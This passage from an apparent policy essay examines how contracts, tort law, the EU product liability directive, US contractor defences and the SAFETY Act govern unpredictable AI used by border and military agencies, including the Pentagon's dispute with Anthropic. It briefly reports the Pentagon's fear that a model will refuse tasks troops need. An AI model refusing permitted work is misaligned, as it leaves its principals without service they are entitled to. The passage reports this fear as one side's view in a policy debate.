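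Because an update can make a warranty worthless, a contractor could promise to give 60 days' notice of a new version and keep the old one running while the agency repeats its tests. The clause should also cover changes to filters and built-in instructions, and allow urgent security fixes to go through faster. Claude is already updated in a similar way on the Pentagon's systems. According to undisputed evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a deployed model cannot change by itself. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test the replacement before approving it for operations. An agency that uses a model over the internet may not have this protection unless its contract provides it.

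To forecast errors, the agency also needs the contractor's test results, including the failures, and logs of what the system did in service. The contractor should not see the agency's own test cases, because it could tune the system to pass them. According to GAO, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal procurement, advises agencies to test with data that the supplier cannot see and that closely resemble the data in actual use. Secrecy can also keep useful information from the supplier. For example, Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, so it presumably learns of most failures there only if the Pentagon or a contractor reports them.

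With staged payment, the agency pays part of the price on delivery, part after a trial and part after, say, a year in service. This can influence even a start-up that damages could not deter, because the agency does not have to recover money it has not yet paid. But a small firm has to pay its engineers in the meantime, so holding back too much may leave the market to richer rivals. The agency can also start small, as Maven's managers did when they awarded relatively small contracts to several suppliers and tested their products before making larger commitments.

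As a last resort, the agency can terminate the contract, for example if wrong referrals fall outside the forecast range for two quarters in a row. The threat is believable only if the agency can manage without the system, so it needs a second supplier or the right to move its data to one. In January 2023 the Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicide risk, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. The tool had never entered production, which presumably made the decision easier.

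### An invented payment clause

An agency could also pay directly for good forecasts. In this invented clause, the border agency withholds £2 million of the contractor's fee for a year. For each referral, the contractor states the probability that the referral is right. At the end of the year, the agency calculates the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between forecast and result. It compares that score with a benchmark of 0.09, the expected score for saying 90% every time.

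Payment = £2 million × (0.09 − score) / 0.09

A supplier that scores 0.0576 improves on the benchmark by 36% and receives £720,000. A perfect forecaster would receive the full £2 million, and one that always forecasts 90% could expect to receive nothing.

The formula rewards honesty. If the contractor believes that a referral has probability p of being right but states f, its expected score for that referral is:

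p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term depends only on how uncertain the referral is. The second is zero when the contractor states the probability it believes, and grows as the stated probability moves away from that belief in either direction. If the contractor claimed 90% for the doubtful referrals, as in the earlier example, its expected payment would fall from £720,000 to £144,000.

This works only if the payment changes in proportion to the score. If the agency paid the whole £2 million for any score below 0.05, a contractor that expected 0.0576 might gamble on extreme forecasts. A contractor close to the benchmark might also gamble if it could never lose money, so the agency should deduct from the rest of the fee when the score is worse than 0.09.

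The supplier must not choose the test cases. If it submitted only the referrals it was sure about, it would score 0.0099 and earn £1.78 million with the same system and the same forecasts. The agency should draw cases at random from live service and have officers check each one fully, including those that look certain.

With small samples, the payment depends heavily on chance. If the agency scores only 100 referrals, a contractor that says 90% every time has about a 6% chance that five or fewer turn out wrong, and it would then receive at least £889,000 despite showing no skill. The careful forecaster's payment would typically vary by about £290,000 in either direction. With 1,000 referrals, the typical variation falls to about £92,000, but officers have ten times as many cases to check.

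The agency must pair this clause with a separate minimum for accuracy, or a system that predictably failed every time would earn the full payment. The two sides also have to agree in advance on what counts as a correct referral, and probably on a neutral assessor, because the agency keeps the money if the forecasts look bad.

Even then, £720,000 would not cover the £1.5 million that a year's testing cost in the earlier example. If the forecasts required all of that testing, the agency would have to withhold about £4.2 million to make them worthwhile for the contractor, which is more than the £3 million a year that the whole contract is worth. The contractor would need another reason to test, such as a required approval process. The payment clause could then encourage it to turn the results into useful forecasts.

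### Thirteen purchases by US agencies

GAO mentions no purchase in which a supplier's pay depended on its forecasts, although OMB's guidance encourages agencies to consider contract incentives. GAO reviewed 13 purchases by the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies. They involved 44 contracts and agreements, awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, for systems that included facial matching at airports and targeting for combat vehicles. The sample does not represent federal purchases in general, and much of the evidence comes from officials describing their own projects.

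Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, struggled to define requirements and contract terms and to decide how to test what they bought. Many lacked access to data scientists who could help, and a warranty is hard to write if nobody on the buyer's side can say what to measure. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce, said that well-defined universal tests for AI do not yet exist.

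Some agencies also lost useful contract terms because they needed to buy quickly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a tool to help communities plan for disasters, but awarding a new contract would have taken too long to meet its deadlines. It used an existing contract instead, and then could not require the supplier to carry out further tests after the award. Officials at Veterans Affairs said that a new contract can take two years, which helps explain why an agency would use an existing one. In another purchase, the General Services Administration bought maintenance software and the supplier added a chatbot. The agency had set no requirements for a chatbot, so there was no agreed standard that it had to meet.

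Most of the contracts were for services rather than products. Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated systems told GAO that the quality of a supplier's service affects results more than the quality of its algorithms. If they are right, terms that apply throughout the contract matter more than a single test on delivery.

GAO mainly criticised agencies for not systematically recording what they learn. FEMA's software for assessing disaster damage from aerial images struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling. Officials also expected it to make mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but did not document the problem, and FEMA renewed the arrangement for another 12 months. Staff elsewhere in the agency could therefore have used the same contract without knowing about errors their colleagues had predicted. The Department of Homeland Security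 has since retired both FEMA tools.

GAO recommended that the four agencies require officials to collect such lessons, including good contract clauses, and all four agreed. A shared record would help a border agency decide which terms to ask for, but suppliers could still refuse them.

### What NSPM-11 requires of contracts

In NSPM-11, the White House tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

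The rule on modification makes behaviour more predictable, because earlier test results still apply to the system in use. But it does not by itself require the agency to repeat those tests before approving a change, and an unchanged system can still behave unexpectedly in new conditions. The rule against disabling mainly keeps the software available to commanders and does not make its behaviour more predictable.

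That rule could remove a safeguard. If the border contractor noticed its software referring hundreds of relief workers, it would have to persuade the agency to switch the system off rather than doing so itself. A contract could reduce the delay by requiring the supplier to report such behaviour within hours and the agency to keep someone on duty who can stop the system.

The memorandum also orders agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This applies to subcontractors too. If a supplier has broken the contract, the agency can terminate for default, and the supplier may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. The agency can also terminate for convenience, which means ending the contract for the government's own reasons, but the government then normally pays for work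 already done. Agency heads can allow exceptions of up to a year, such as for urgent operations or testing, and must report each exception within 30 days to two of the President's assistants.

Since the policies cover reliability and testing, an agency could in principle use this rule against a firm that kept delivering poorly tested systems. But the rule concerns the company's conduct rather than the system's errors, so a contractor that cooperated fully would probably not be penalised even if its software kept behaving unpredictably. The policies also cover rapid adoption and ideological bias, so a supplier may worry more about a policy dispute with the agency than about its system's forecasts.

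The defence and intelligence agencies were also to revise their purchasing by early October 2026 so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Having alternatives makes their threats to terminate a contract more believable, but they must then forecast the failures of more models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also use a contract to limit what the buyer does, and the White House issued NSPM-11 during a dispute over such limits. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, in talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those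 two prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

The talks failed. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

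The Pentagon argues that commanders and elected leaders, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, a senior official, said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. He also warned that the company might alter or disable the model during operations. The government later emphasised the risk that Anthropic might deliver a subverted update. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

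Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that its limits on the use of its models reflect what it knows about how they behave and fail. It also objects to mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and argues that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. It accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help the department switch suppliers. It says it cannot see, alter or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, and that its limits exist only in the contract.

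The dispute is partly about predictability. The Pentagon fears that a model will refuse a task when troops need it, and Anthropic fears that a model will make an unexpected lethal mistake. Testing could help with either problem. The Pentagon could measure how often each version refuses realistic military requests, and a contract could set a maximum rate. Anthropic could state that it does not vouch for the model in autonomous weapons, which would leave the Pentagon free to use it there at its own risk. But Anthropic would still be supplying a model for a use it considers unsafe, and the statement would not address its objection to surveillance or settle who should have the final say. An any-lawful-use clause leaves the agency to find out where the model is reliable.

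The courts have so far reached opposite results under the two laws. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misapplied the statute. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but confirmed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers.

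On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether the company met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

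On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

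## When developers and contractors can be sued

A wrongly detained traveller who cannot enforce the agency's contract usually has to sue the supplier under tort law, which covers harm even between people who have no contract with each other. The main claims are negligence and product liability, and for product liability it can be enough to prove that the product was defective. Military suppliers in the United States have defences that can defeat either claim, though the Supreme Court narrowed one of them in April 2026.

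### A negligence claim from harm to judgment

Suppose the traveller system refers a nurse who commutes across the border. Officers detain her overnight and break her wrist while restraining her, and she sues the contractor.

A traveller harmed by a border system who sues its contractor has to show that the contractor owed her a duty of care. English courts have accepted since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) that a manufacturer can owe a duty to people who did not buy its product if it could foresee that carelessness would injure them. Travellers are the people a border system would most obviously harm, so the system's unpredictability is not much of an obstacle to showing a duty.

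It matters more when she tries to show that the contractor breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would have. She might say that the contractor should have tested the software on regular commuters. The contractor might answer that nobody in the industry does this and that nobody can test every group. That answer sounds more convincing when less is known about how such systems fail.

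Even if the contractor was careless, she may be unable to prove that its carelessness caused her detention. In the earlier example, testing would have cut wrongful detentions from 400 to 200, so there is a 50% chance that it would have spared any given detainee. A civil court normally requires more than 50%. Unless somebody can work out whose detentions the tests would have prevented, all 400 people could lose, although the lack of testing caused 200 of the detentions.

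The officer's role complicates causation further. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish between setups in which a person can only let the machine continue or stop it, makes the final choice, or works back and forth with the machine. They argue that there is a trade-off between making a decision explainable and being able to say who is legally responsible for it. If the officer only pressed "continue", the link between the software and the nurse's detention is fairly direct. If he went back and forth with the software six times about her, there may be a better record of why she was detained, but the contractor can more easily argue that his judgement was the cause.

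She also has to show that the harm was of a foreseeable kind. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), oil from a ship caught fire in Sydney Harbour and damaged a wharf. The ship's charterers were not liable for the fire because, on the evidence, nobody could reasonably have foreseen that the oil would burn on water. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole and an explosion burned him. He won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps unattended, even though the explosion was not. *Hughes* helps the nurse because she can argue that how the system came to select her is a detail, like the explosion, and did not have to be foreseeable. The contractor will argue that it did.

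Courts readily compensate a broken wrist, but winning damages for a night in a cell is harder because negligence law developed mainly around physical injury and property damage. The plaintiff also has to prove her case with evidence held mostly by the contractor and the agency.

### The new European rules on defective products

Several of these obstacles are lower under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which member states must apply to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive that it replaces. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The new directive expressly includes software. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software that customers use as an online service, and AI systems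 among the products covered.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. It does not have to ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the particular harm. A system can fail this test even when it works exactly as designed, so the directive could cover outcomes that are correct but unwanted. The test is hard to apply to weapons because they are meant to be dangerous. Still, if a missile hits an ambulance instead of the tank its operator chose, the ambulance crew could reasonably argue that they were entitled to expect more safety.

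The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If the nurse presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the contractor to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. If the contractor doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes it once she shows that it is likely. The contractor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

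These disclosure duties and presumptions help claimants less when the defendant supplies a security agency. The contractor has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so if the logs are on the agency's classified servers, it may face no presumption for failing to disclose them. If the system is exempt from the AI Act, a claimant cannot rely on a breach of the Act's safety rules. Someone who does not know which software referred her will also find it hard to show that it was probably defective or probably caused her harm.

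However, the contractor cannot use the officer's mistake or a contract term to limit what it owes the nurse. Under a special rule for small software firms, a manufacturer that builds such a firm's software into its own product can agree to waive its right to recover money from the firm. The firm might then owe the manufacturer nothing, but the manufacturer would have more reason to test the software before using it.

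The biggest obstacle for most travellers is the limited list of damage that counts, which covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not include loss of liberty. The nurse can claim for her wrist, but someone who only spent a night in a cell would have to rely on other national law. Suppose 20 of the 400 people wrongly detained each year suffer a recognised injury worth £10,000 each. The contractor would owe £200,000, and tests costing £1.5 million that halved this sum would save it £100,000.

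A claimant must also sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. But the right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. An agency that keeps its use of a system secret for long enough may therefore protect the supplier from most claims.

### Risks that science could not detect

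A manufacturer can escape liability under the directive by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence protects makers of unpredictable AI less than it might seem to, because it depends on whether the defect was discoverable, regardless of what the contractor knew or what it would have cost to find out. Testing the traveller system on a sample of commuters could have revealed the problem with nurses. A simulated earthquake would probably have revealed the problem with relief workers too, though developers might not have thought to run one.

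An English case about the older version of the defence supports the same conclusion. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions, in some cases before any test could identify the infected bags. The High Court rejected the defence because doctors already knew that some blood carried the infection, even if they could not tell which. Developers likewise know that learned systems make unexpected errors in groups missing from the tests, so a contractor may not be able to use the defence just because it could not have known which group. It would have a stronger defence if its model passed every known kind of test and then behaved differently in service, though even this might count as a known risk because researchers have already warned of it. Courts in the EU do not have to follow the English ruling.

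The relevant knowledge includes anything scientists learn while the manufacturer still controls the product, and a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. A contractor that maintains its software therefore has a reason to keep looking for faults after delivery. If the agency takes a copy and refuses all further changes, the contractor could argue that it no longer has control.

Member states can also abolish the defence. They may keep existing laws that do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and they may pass new ones for specific categories of product if those laws are proportionate and in the public interest. A state could in principle pass such a law for border software, which would give contractors a reason to pay for research into risks that nobody yet knows how to detect.

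### Products made for the state, and bills that stalled

Unlike the AI Act, the directive has no exemption for defence or national security. It applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which seems to include software that a contractor sells to an agency. An agency that writes software for its own use is probably not covered, because it is not acting commercially. Governments may still argue that the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, limit the directive in secret or military cases, and courts have not yet applied the new text.

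A manufacturer also has a defence if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. A specification in a purchase contract is not obviously a legal requirement, so a firm that built exactly what a ministry ordered may still be liable.

In September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover fault-based claims that the product rules miss. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. That might have helped some travellers who lost only their liberty. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year.

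In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the maker of the chatbot Character.AI. That September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law.

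### The government contractor defence

An American military supplier can also argue that it only built what the government ordered. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded him $725,000. The justices ruled by five votes to four that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

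- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to those specifications; and
- the supplier warned the United States about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

They reasoned that military design choices often trade safety against combat effectiveness, and that Congress had protected such choices from lawsuits against the government. If people could sue the supplier instead, the government would pay anyway through higher prices. Requiring a specification ensures that an official considered the feature in question, and the warning requirement removes the supplier's incentive to keep quiet about a danger.

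The court also said the defence would not apply if an official ordered stock helicopters by model number, because the government would have no real interest in which way the hatch opened. Nor would it apply if the government specified only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, because the maker could meet that specification and still include any safety feature that state law required. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, worried that approval could be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official without the expertise to notice a defect.

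### Whether learned behaviour can meet a specification

*The Dual-Use AI Boom* argues that all three conditions are harder to meet for AI. Specifications tend to describe what a system should achieve rather than how it works, whether the system conforms to them is a matter of probability, and the contractor usually understands the system's failures better than the government does. The added difficulty probably depends on what the official approved.

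Suppose an American border agency requires only that nine in ten referrals be right, and suppose courts apply the government contractor defence to the agency's equipment as well as the military's. The contract is like an order for an air conditioner that specifies only its cooling capacity. The defence should fail because the contractor could meet the target without singling out commuting nurses, and so could obey both the contract and a duty to take care.

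If the agency approves the finished model itself, including all of its billions of numerical settings, that approval should not count. The specification is supposed to show that an official considered the feature, and an official can't tell from those numbers how the software will treat nurses. A judge who read the requirement literally might still accept the approval, because no specification could be more precise and the contractor can prove conformity by comparing two files.

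The contractor has the strongest defence if the agency approves the behaviour. The agency might accept a written forecast of wrong referrals, including up to 150 commuters a year, because it thinks the smugglers it will catch justify them. A lawsuit by one of those commuters would then challenge the government's own decision. A lawsuit by the relief workers would do the same if the agency itself had specified the pattern they matched.

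Learned behaviour can therefore meet a reasonably precise specification, but only one that sets how often an outcome may occur across many cases. The specification also has to allow for chance. A system whose true error rate is exactly 10% would make more than 1,030 wrong referrals in about one year in six, so a limit of 1,000 would often make a sound system look defective.

Read this way, the defence gives contractors a reason to make their systems predictable. A firm that forecasts its software's errors and persuades the government to accept them is safer from lawsuits than one whose software makes errors nobody expected. The rule on warnings has the opposite effect because it covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a contractor that never tested its software on commuters has no test results to disclose. Brennan complained that a supplier could use the defence even for a blatant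 defect, as long as the supplier had missed it. An agency can partly correct this by specifying the tests as well as the product.

Many purchases of AI will not qualify for the *Boyle* defense. A general-purpose model that the Pentagon adopts within 30 days of release looks more like a stock helicopter than a custom-built one. Even custom contracts can be vague. *Has the law of products liability kept up* (2025), in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, discusses a $21.88 billion military project awarded to Microsoft. The Army's only test of the system was whether soldiers accepted it, but a 2022 audit found that the product description included no way to measure their acceptance. According to the article, manufacturers that rely on *Boyle* in such a case face a significant risk.

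### Contractors on the battlefield

US law also has a defence for wartime harm. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence but excludes claims "arising out of the combatant activities" of the armed forces in wartime. The Act does not protect contractors, but several appeals courts have extended the exclusion to them. One such case, *Koohi v. United States* (1992), arose after a US Navy cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner. The court barred the victims' relatives from suing the makers of the ship's air defence system, reasoning that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force.

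The federal appeals court in Washington went further in *Saleh v. Titan Corp* (2009), a case about Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Former detainees alleged that interrogators from the company CACI and interpreters from Titan had tortured them. The majority rejected their tort claims because the contractors were integrated into combat activities under military command. It argued that tort law tries to discourage risk-taking, which makes little sense in combat, and that contractors and the military would spend the trial blaming each other. Judge Merrick Garland, dissenting, replied that nobody claimed the military had authorised the abuse, so the lawsuit challenged no military decision. He also asked where the majority's reasoning would stop, since the Federal Tort Claims Act, on which the majority relied, also excludes claims for assault and for anything that happens abroad.

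In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the US Supreme Court largely adopted Garland's view. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan blew himself up, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to stop him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber. He had borrowed tools he did not need for his job and used them to build the bomb, and on the day of the attack he walked around the base unescorted for nearly an hour. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's claim because it arose from combat.

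The justices voted six to three to let the claim proceed. They held that a contractor has no such protection for conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised. Even if the government's interest in its battlefield decisions can override state law, it can do so only for conduct that a court can fairly treat as the military's own decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that the ruling also overturned the tests used by other appeals courts, including the one in Washington. The VFW (2026), an American veterans' organisation, welcomed the ruling as restoring a way for injured service members to hold contractors to account.

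After *Hencely*, whether the maker of targeting software can be sued depends largely on whose decision caused the harm. Suppose the software marks an American patrol as the enemy and a commander orders a strike. If the contractor delivered what the Army specified and the claim is about the commander's choice to trust the software, the contractor may still have a defence. If the contract required a test on images of American vehicles and the contractor skipped it, the injured soldiers can probably sue. Detailed testing clauses therefore help people who never signed the contract, because a breach shows that the contractor departed from its instructions. It is less clear that the ruling helps civilians like those on the Iranian airliner, since firing a weapon is more obviously the military's own decision.

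Contractors may also face claims over what their customers do. *The Dual-Use AI Boom* cites *Al Shimari v. CACI*, another Abu Ghraib case, in which a split appeals court made it possible to hold contractors liable for conspiracy under the Alien Tort Statute. The statute lets foreigners sue in American courts over certain violations of international law, and the article suggests that such claims could extend to AI targeting.

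### Secret evidence

A claim that survives these defences can still fail because the evidence is secret. Under the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the US government can withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Only the government can claim the privilege, but suppliers can benefit from it. In 1987 Iraqi missiles hit the USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. Families sued the makers of the Phalanx, an automatic gun designed to shoot down such missiles. In *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims because a trial over the gun's alleged defects would have risked revealing its capabilities and limits.

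The makers of AI weapons could benefit in the same way. An injured person needs a careful forecast of when a targeting system fails, but that forecast would also help an enemy make the system fail. The better the forecast, the stronger the government's reason to keep it secret. The government does not claim the state secrets privilege lightly, and the Supreme Court has called it "the option of last resort", but the government had not ruled it out in *Hencely*.

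### Combat immunity in Britain

British courts developed combat immunity mainly in claims against the government, but it depends less on who made the harmful decision than on when and where they made it. In *Mulcahy v Ministry of Defence* (1996), a soldier whose hearing a howitzer had damaged during the Gulf War lost his case because soldiers owe each other no duty of care in battle. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court kept this immunity narrow. After one British tank fired on another in Iraq, the claimants alleged that the ministry had failed to fit available identification equipment and to train crews adequately in recognising vehicles. The court let the negligence claims proceed by four votes to three, because the ministry might have made those decisions far from the battlefield.

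Under that approach, a commander who follows a wrong recommendation under fire would probably be immune, while the ministry that chose and tested the software a year earlier might not be. That gives the ministry a reason to test properly before deployment. Britain appears to have no close equivalent of *Boyle*, so a supplier would rely on ordinary negligence rules and the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which still contains a defence for undetectable defects. Secrecy is also less likely to end a British case, because judges can hear sensitive evidence in closed sessions.

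### What the defences protect and what they cost

The best argument for protecting contractors is that lawsuits against them can become trials of military decisions. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, noted that Fluor planned to blame the Army for letting a former Taliban member onto the base. Its lawyers might question commanders and demand sensitive documents. Under South Carolina law, Fluor might also have to pay all compensatory damages even if the military was partly to blame. This concern is greater for AI, because a contractor can nearly always say that the operators misused its software. But the majority replied that American courts have heard claims about wartime conduct since at least 1804, when the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship on orders that went beyond the law.

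The argument about price is weaker. Suppliers will pass on the cost of damages, but that can help the more careful one win the contract. On the earlier figures, if courts make suppliers pay for all the harm they cause, a firm that does not test must add £4 million a year to its price, while one that tests adds only £3.5 million and so can bid less. If a defence removes all liability, the careful firm still adds £1.5 million for tests and the careless one adds nothing. Brennan similarly argued in *Boyle* that the majority had counted only the cost of liability, when the government also gains if liability leads to equipment that kills fewer soldiers.

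Suppliers might also refuse to sell. After *Hencely*, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were poised to reconsider how they handle risk and pricing. A leading AI developer could afford to turn down military work, so the government may have to offer some protection. A legal defence covering only choices that officials made knowingly would respect military judgement and still leave contractors liable for carelessness, such as skipping tests.

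Congress can change how far contractors are protected from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, including a statute that restores broad protection in combat, one that protects only contractors following specific government commands, and one that rules out the combat defence for contractors. Congress has already passed a law that expressly shields contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme.

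## Liability shields, indemnities and insurance

Under the contractor and combat defences, a supplier learns whether it has protection only after someone sues. A government can also promise protection beforehand, in return for evidence that the supplier took care. Whether the promise encourages the supplier to forecast its system's errors depends on what evidence the government asks for and how much liability the protection removes.

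### The SAFETY Act

The US Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 because makers of security equipment feared that lawsuits after a single terrorist attack could ruin them. The Act limits such lawsuits if the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has approved the technology, which can include software and services.

A seller registers with the department, can ask for a consultation, and then files one of the forms in DHS's *SAFETY Act Application Kit*. It has to describe the technology and show how it meets the criteria in the Act. DHS considers whether the technology works and is ready to use, what scientific studies can show about its ability to reduce harm, how much the seller might owe after an attack, and whether the seller would withhold the technology without protection. It also examines the seller's insurance. As a basic guideline, DHS matches the level of protection to how much use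 the technology has had:

| Award | Past use | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing designation | None in operations | A cap on liability during trials |
| Designation | Some | A cap on liability |
| Certification | Substantial | The same cap, and a presumption that the government contractor defence applies |

The cap on the seller's liability equals the amount of insurance that DHS requires it to carry. Suppose the cap is $50 million and an attack causes $400 million of harm for which the seller would otherwise be liable. The seller's insurer pays $50 million, and the victims must find the rest elsewhere or go without. They can sue only in federal court and cannot win punitive damages. The cap saves a rich company a large sum. A start-up with $3 million could not have paid more than that without insurance, so the insurance requirement may increase what victims receive.

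For certification, DHS also reviews the design and decides whether the technology will perform as intended, conform to the seller's specifications and be safe to use. The seller must supply safety and hazard analyses. Once the technology is certified, courts presume that the contractor defence protects the seller, even if the customer is a private business such as a football stadium. A claimant can overcome the presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller submitted to DHS. A seller that tested carelessly but reported the results honestly therefore keeps its protection.

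The Act covers only claims that arise from an act of terrorism. The contractor could use the shield if the traveller system let a bomber through, but not if it caused a nurse to be wrongfully detained when no attack had occurred. The shield therefore reduces the contractor's liability for missed attackers but not for false alarms.

It also protects the seller's customers, which weakens their incentive to train the people who operate the equipment. Courts have had few chances to apply the Act. After the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, the hotel company MGM relied on a security contractor's certification in lawsuits it brought against victims, but it settled before a court decided whether the Act applied. Certification has also lowered some holders' insurance premiums, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Tech Trends*.

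### AI products that already have protection

Several AI products have received SAFETY Act designation. ZeroEyes, which looks for guns in security camera video, moved from the developmental award to full designation, according to Defense and Munitions. Security Systems News' *ZeroEyes achieves full SAFETY Act Designation* adds that the company had to show successful deployment and thorough testing. Its protection lasts until mid-2029. DHS designated a rival gun detector, Omnilert, in 2025, and both of Evolv's AI systems for screening people and bags for weapons are now also designated.

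The Act does not name predictability among its criteria. Potomac Officers Club's *Evolv Technology's Weapon Detection Solution Meets DHS Performance Standards* also omits it from the standards that Evolv described after its walk-through scanner, Express, won designation, which were operational use and effectiveness, manufacturing and quality assurance, and customer feedback. The requirement that a certified technology "perform as intended" is closer to a test of predictability, but the traveller system would have met it even on the night of the earthquake.

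The Evolv case also shows why effectiveness is a poor substitute for predictability. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of exaggerating how well its Express scanner detected weapons and ignored harmless items, and the company settled. A school that buys a scanner needs to know which knives it will miss and how many lunch boxes it will stop. DHS could ask applicants for SAFETY Act protection to forecast this, then compare the forecast with the results of a trial. The Act's criteria seem broad enough to allow this, so Congress might not need to pass a new statute.

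### Indemnities for unusually hazardous work

Under an indemnity, the contractor remains liable but the government pays. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the US government indemnify contractors whose work involves nuclear risks or is unusually hazardous, such as handling missile fuel. The standard clause covers only risks defined in the contract, and only losses that insurance does not pay, as SamSearch's *FAR 52.250-1 Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (2026) explains. The agency head must approve the indemnity, can require the contractor to carry insurance, and has the final say.

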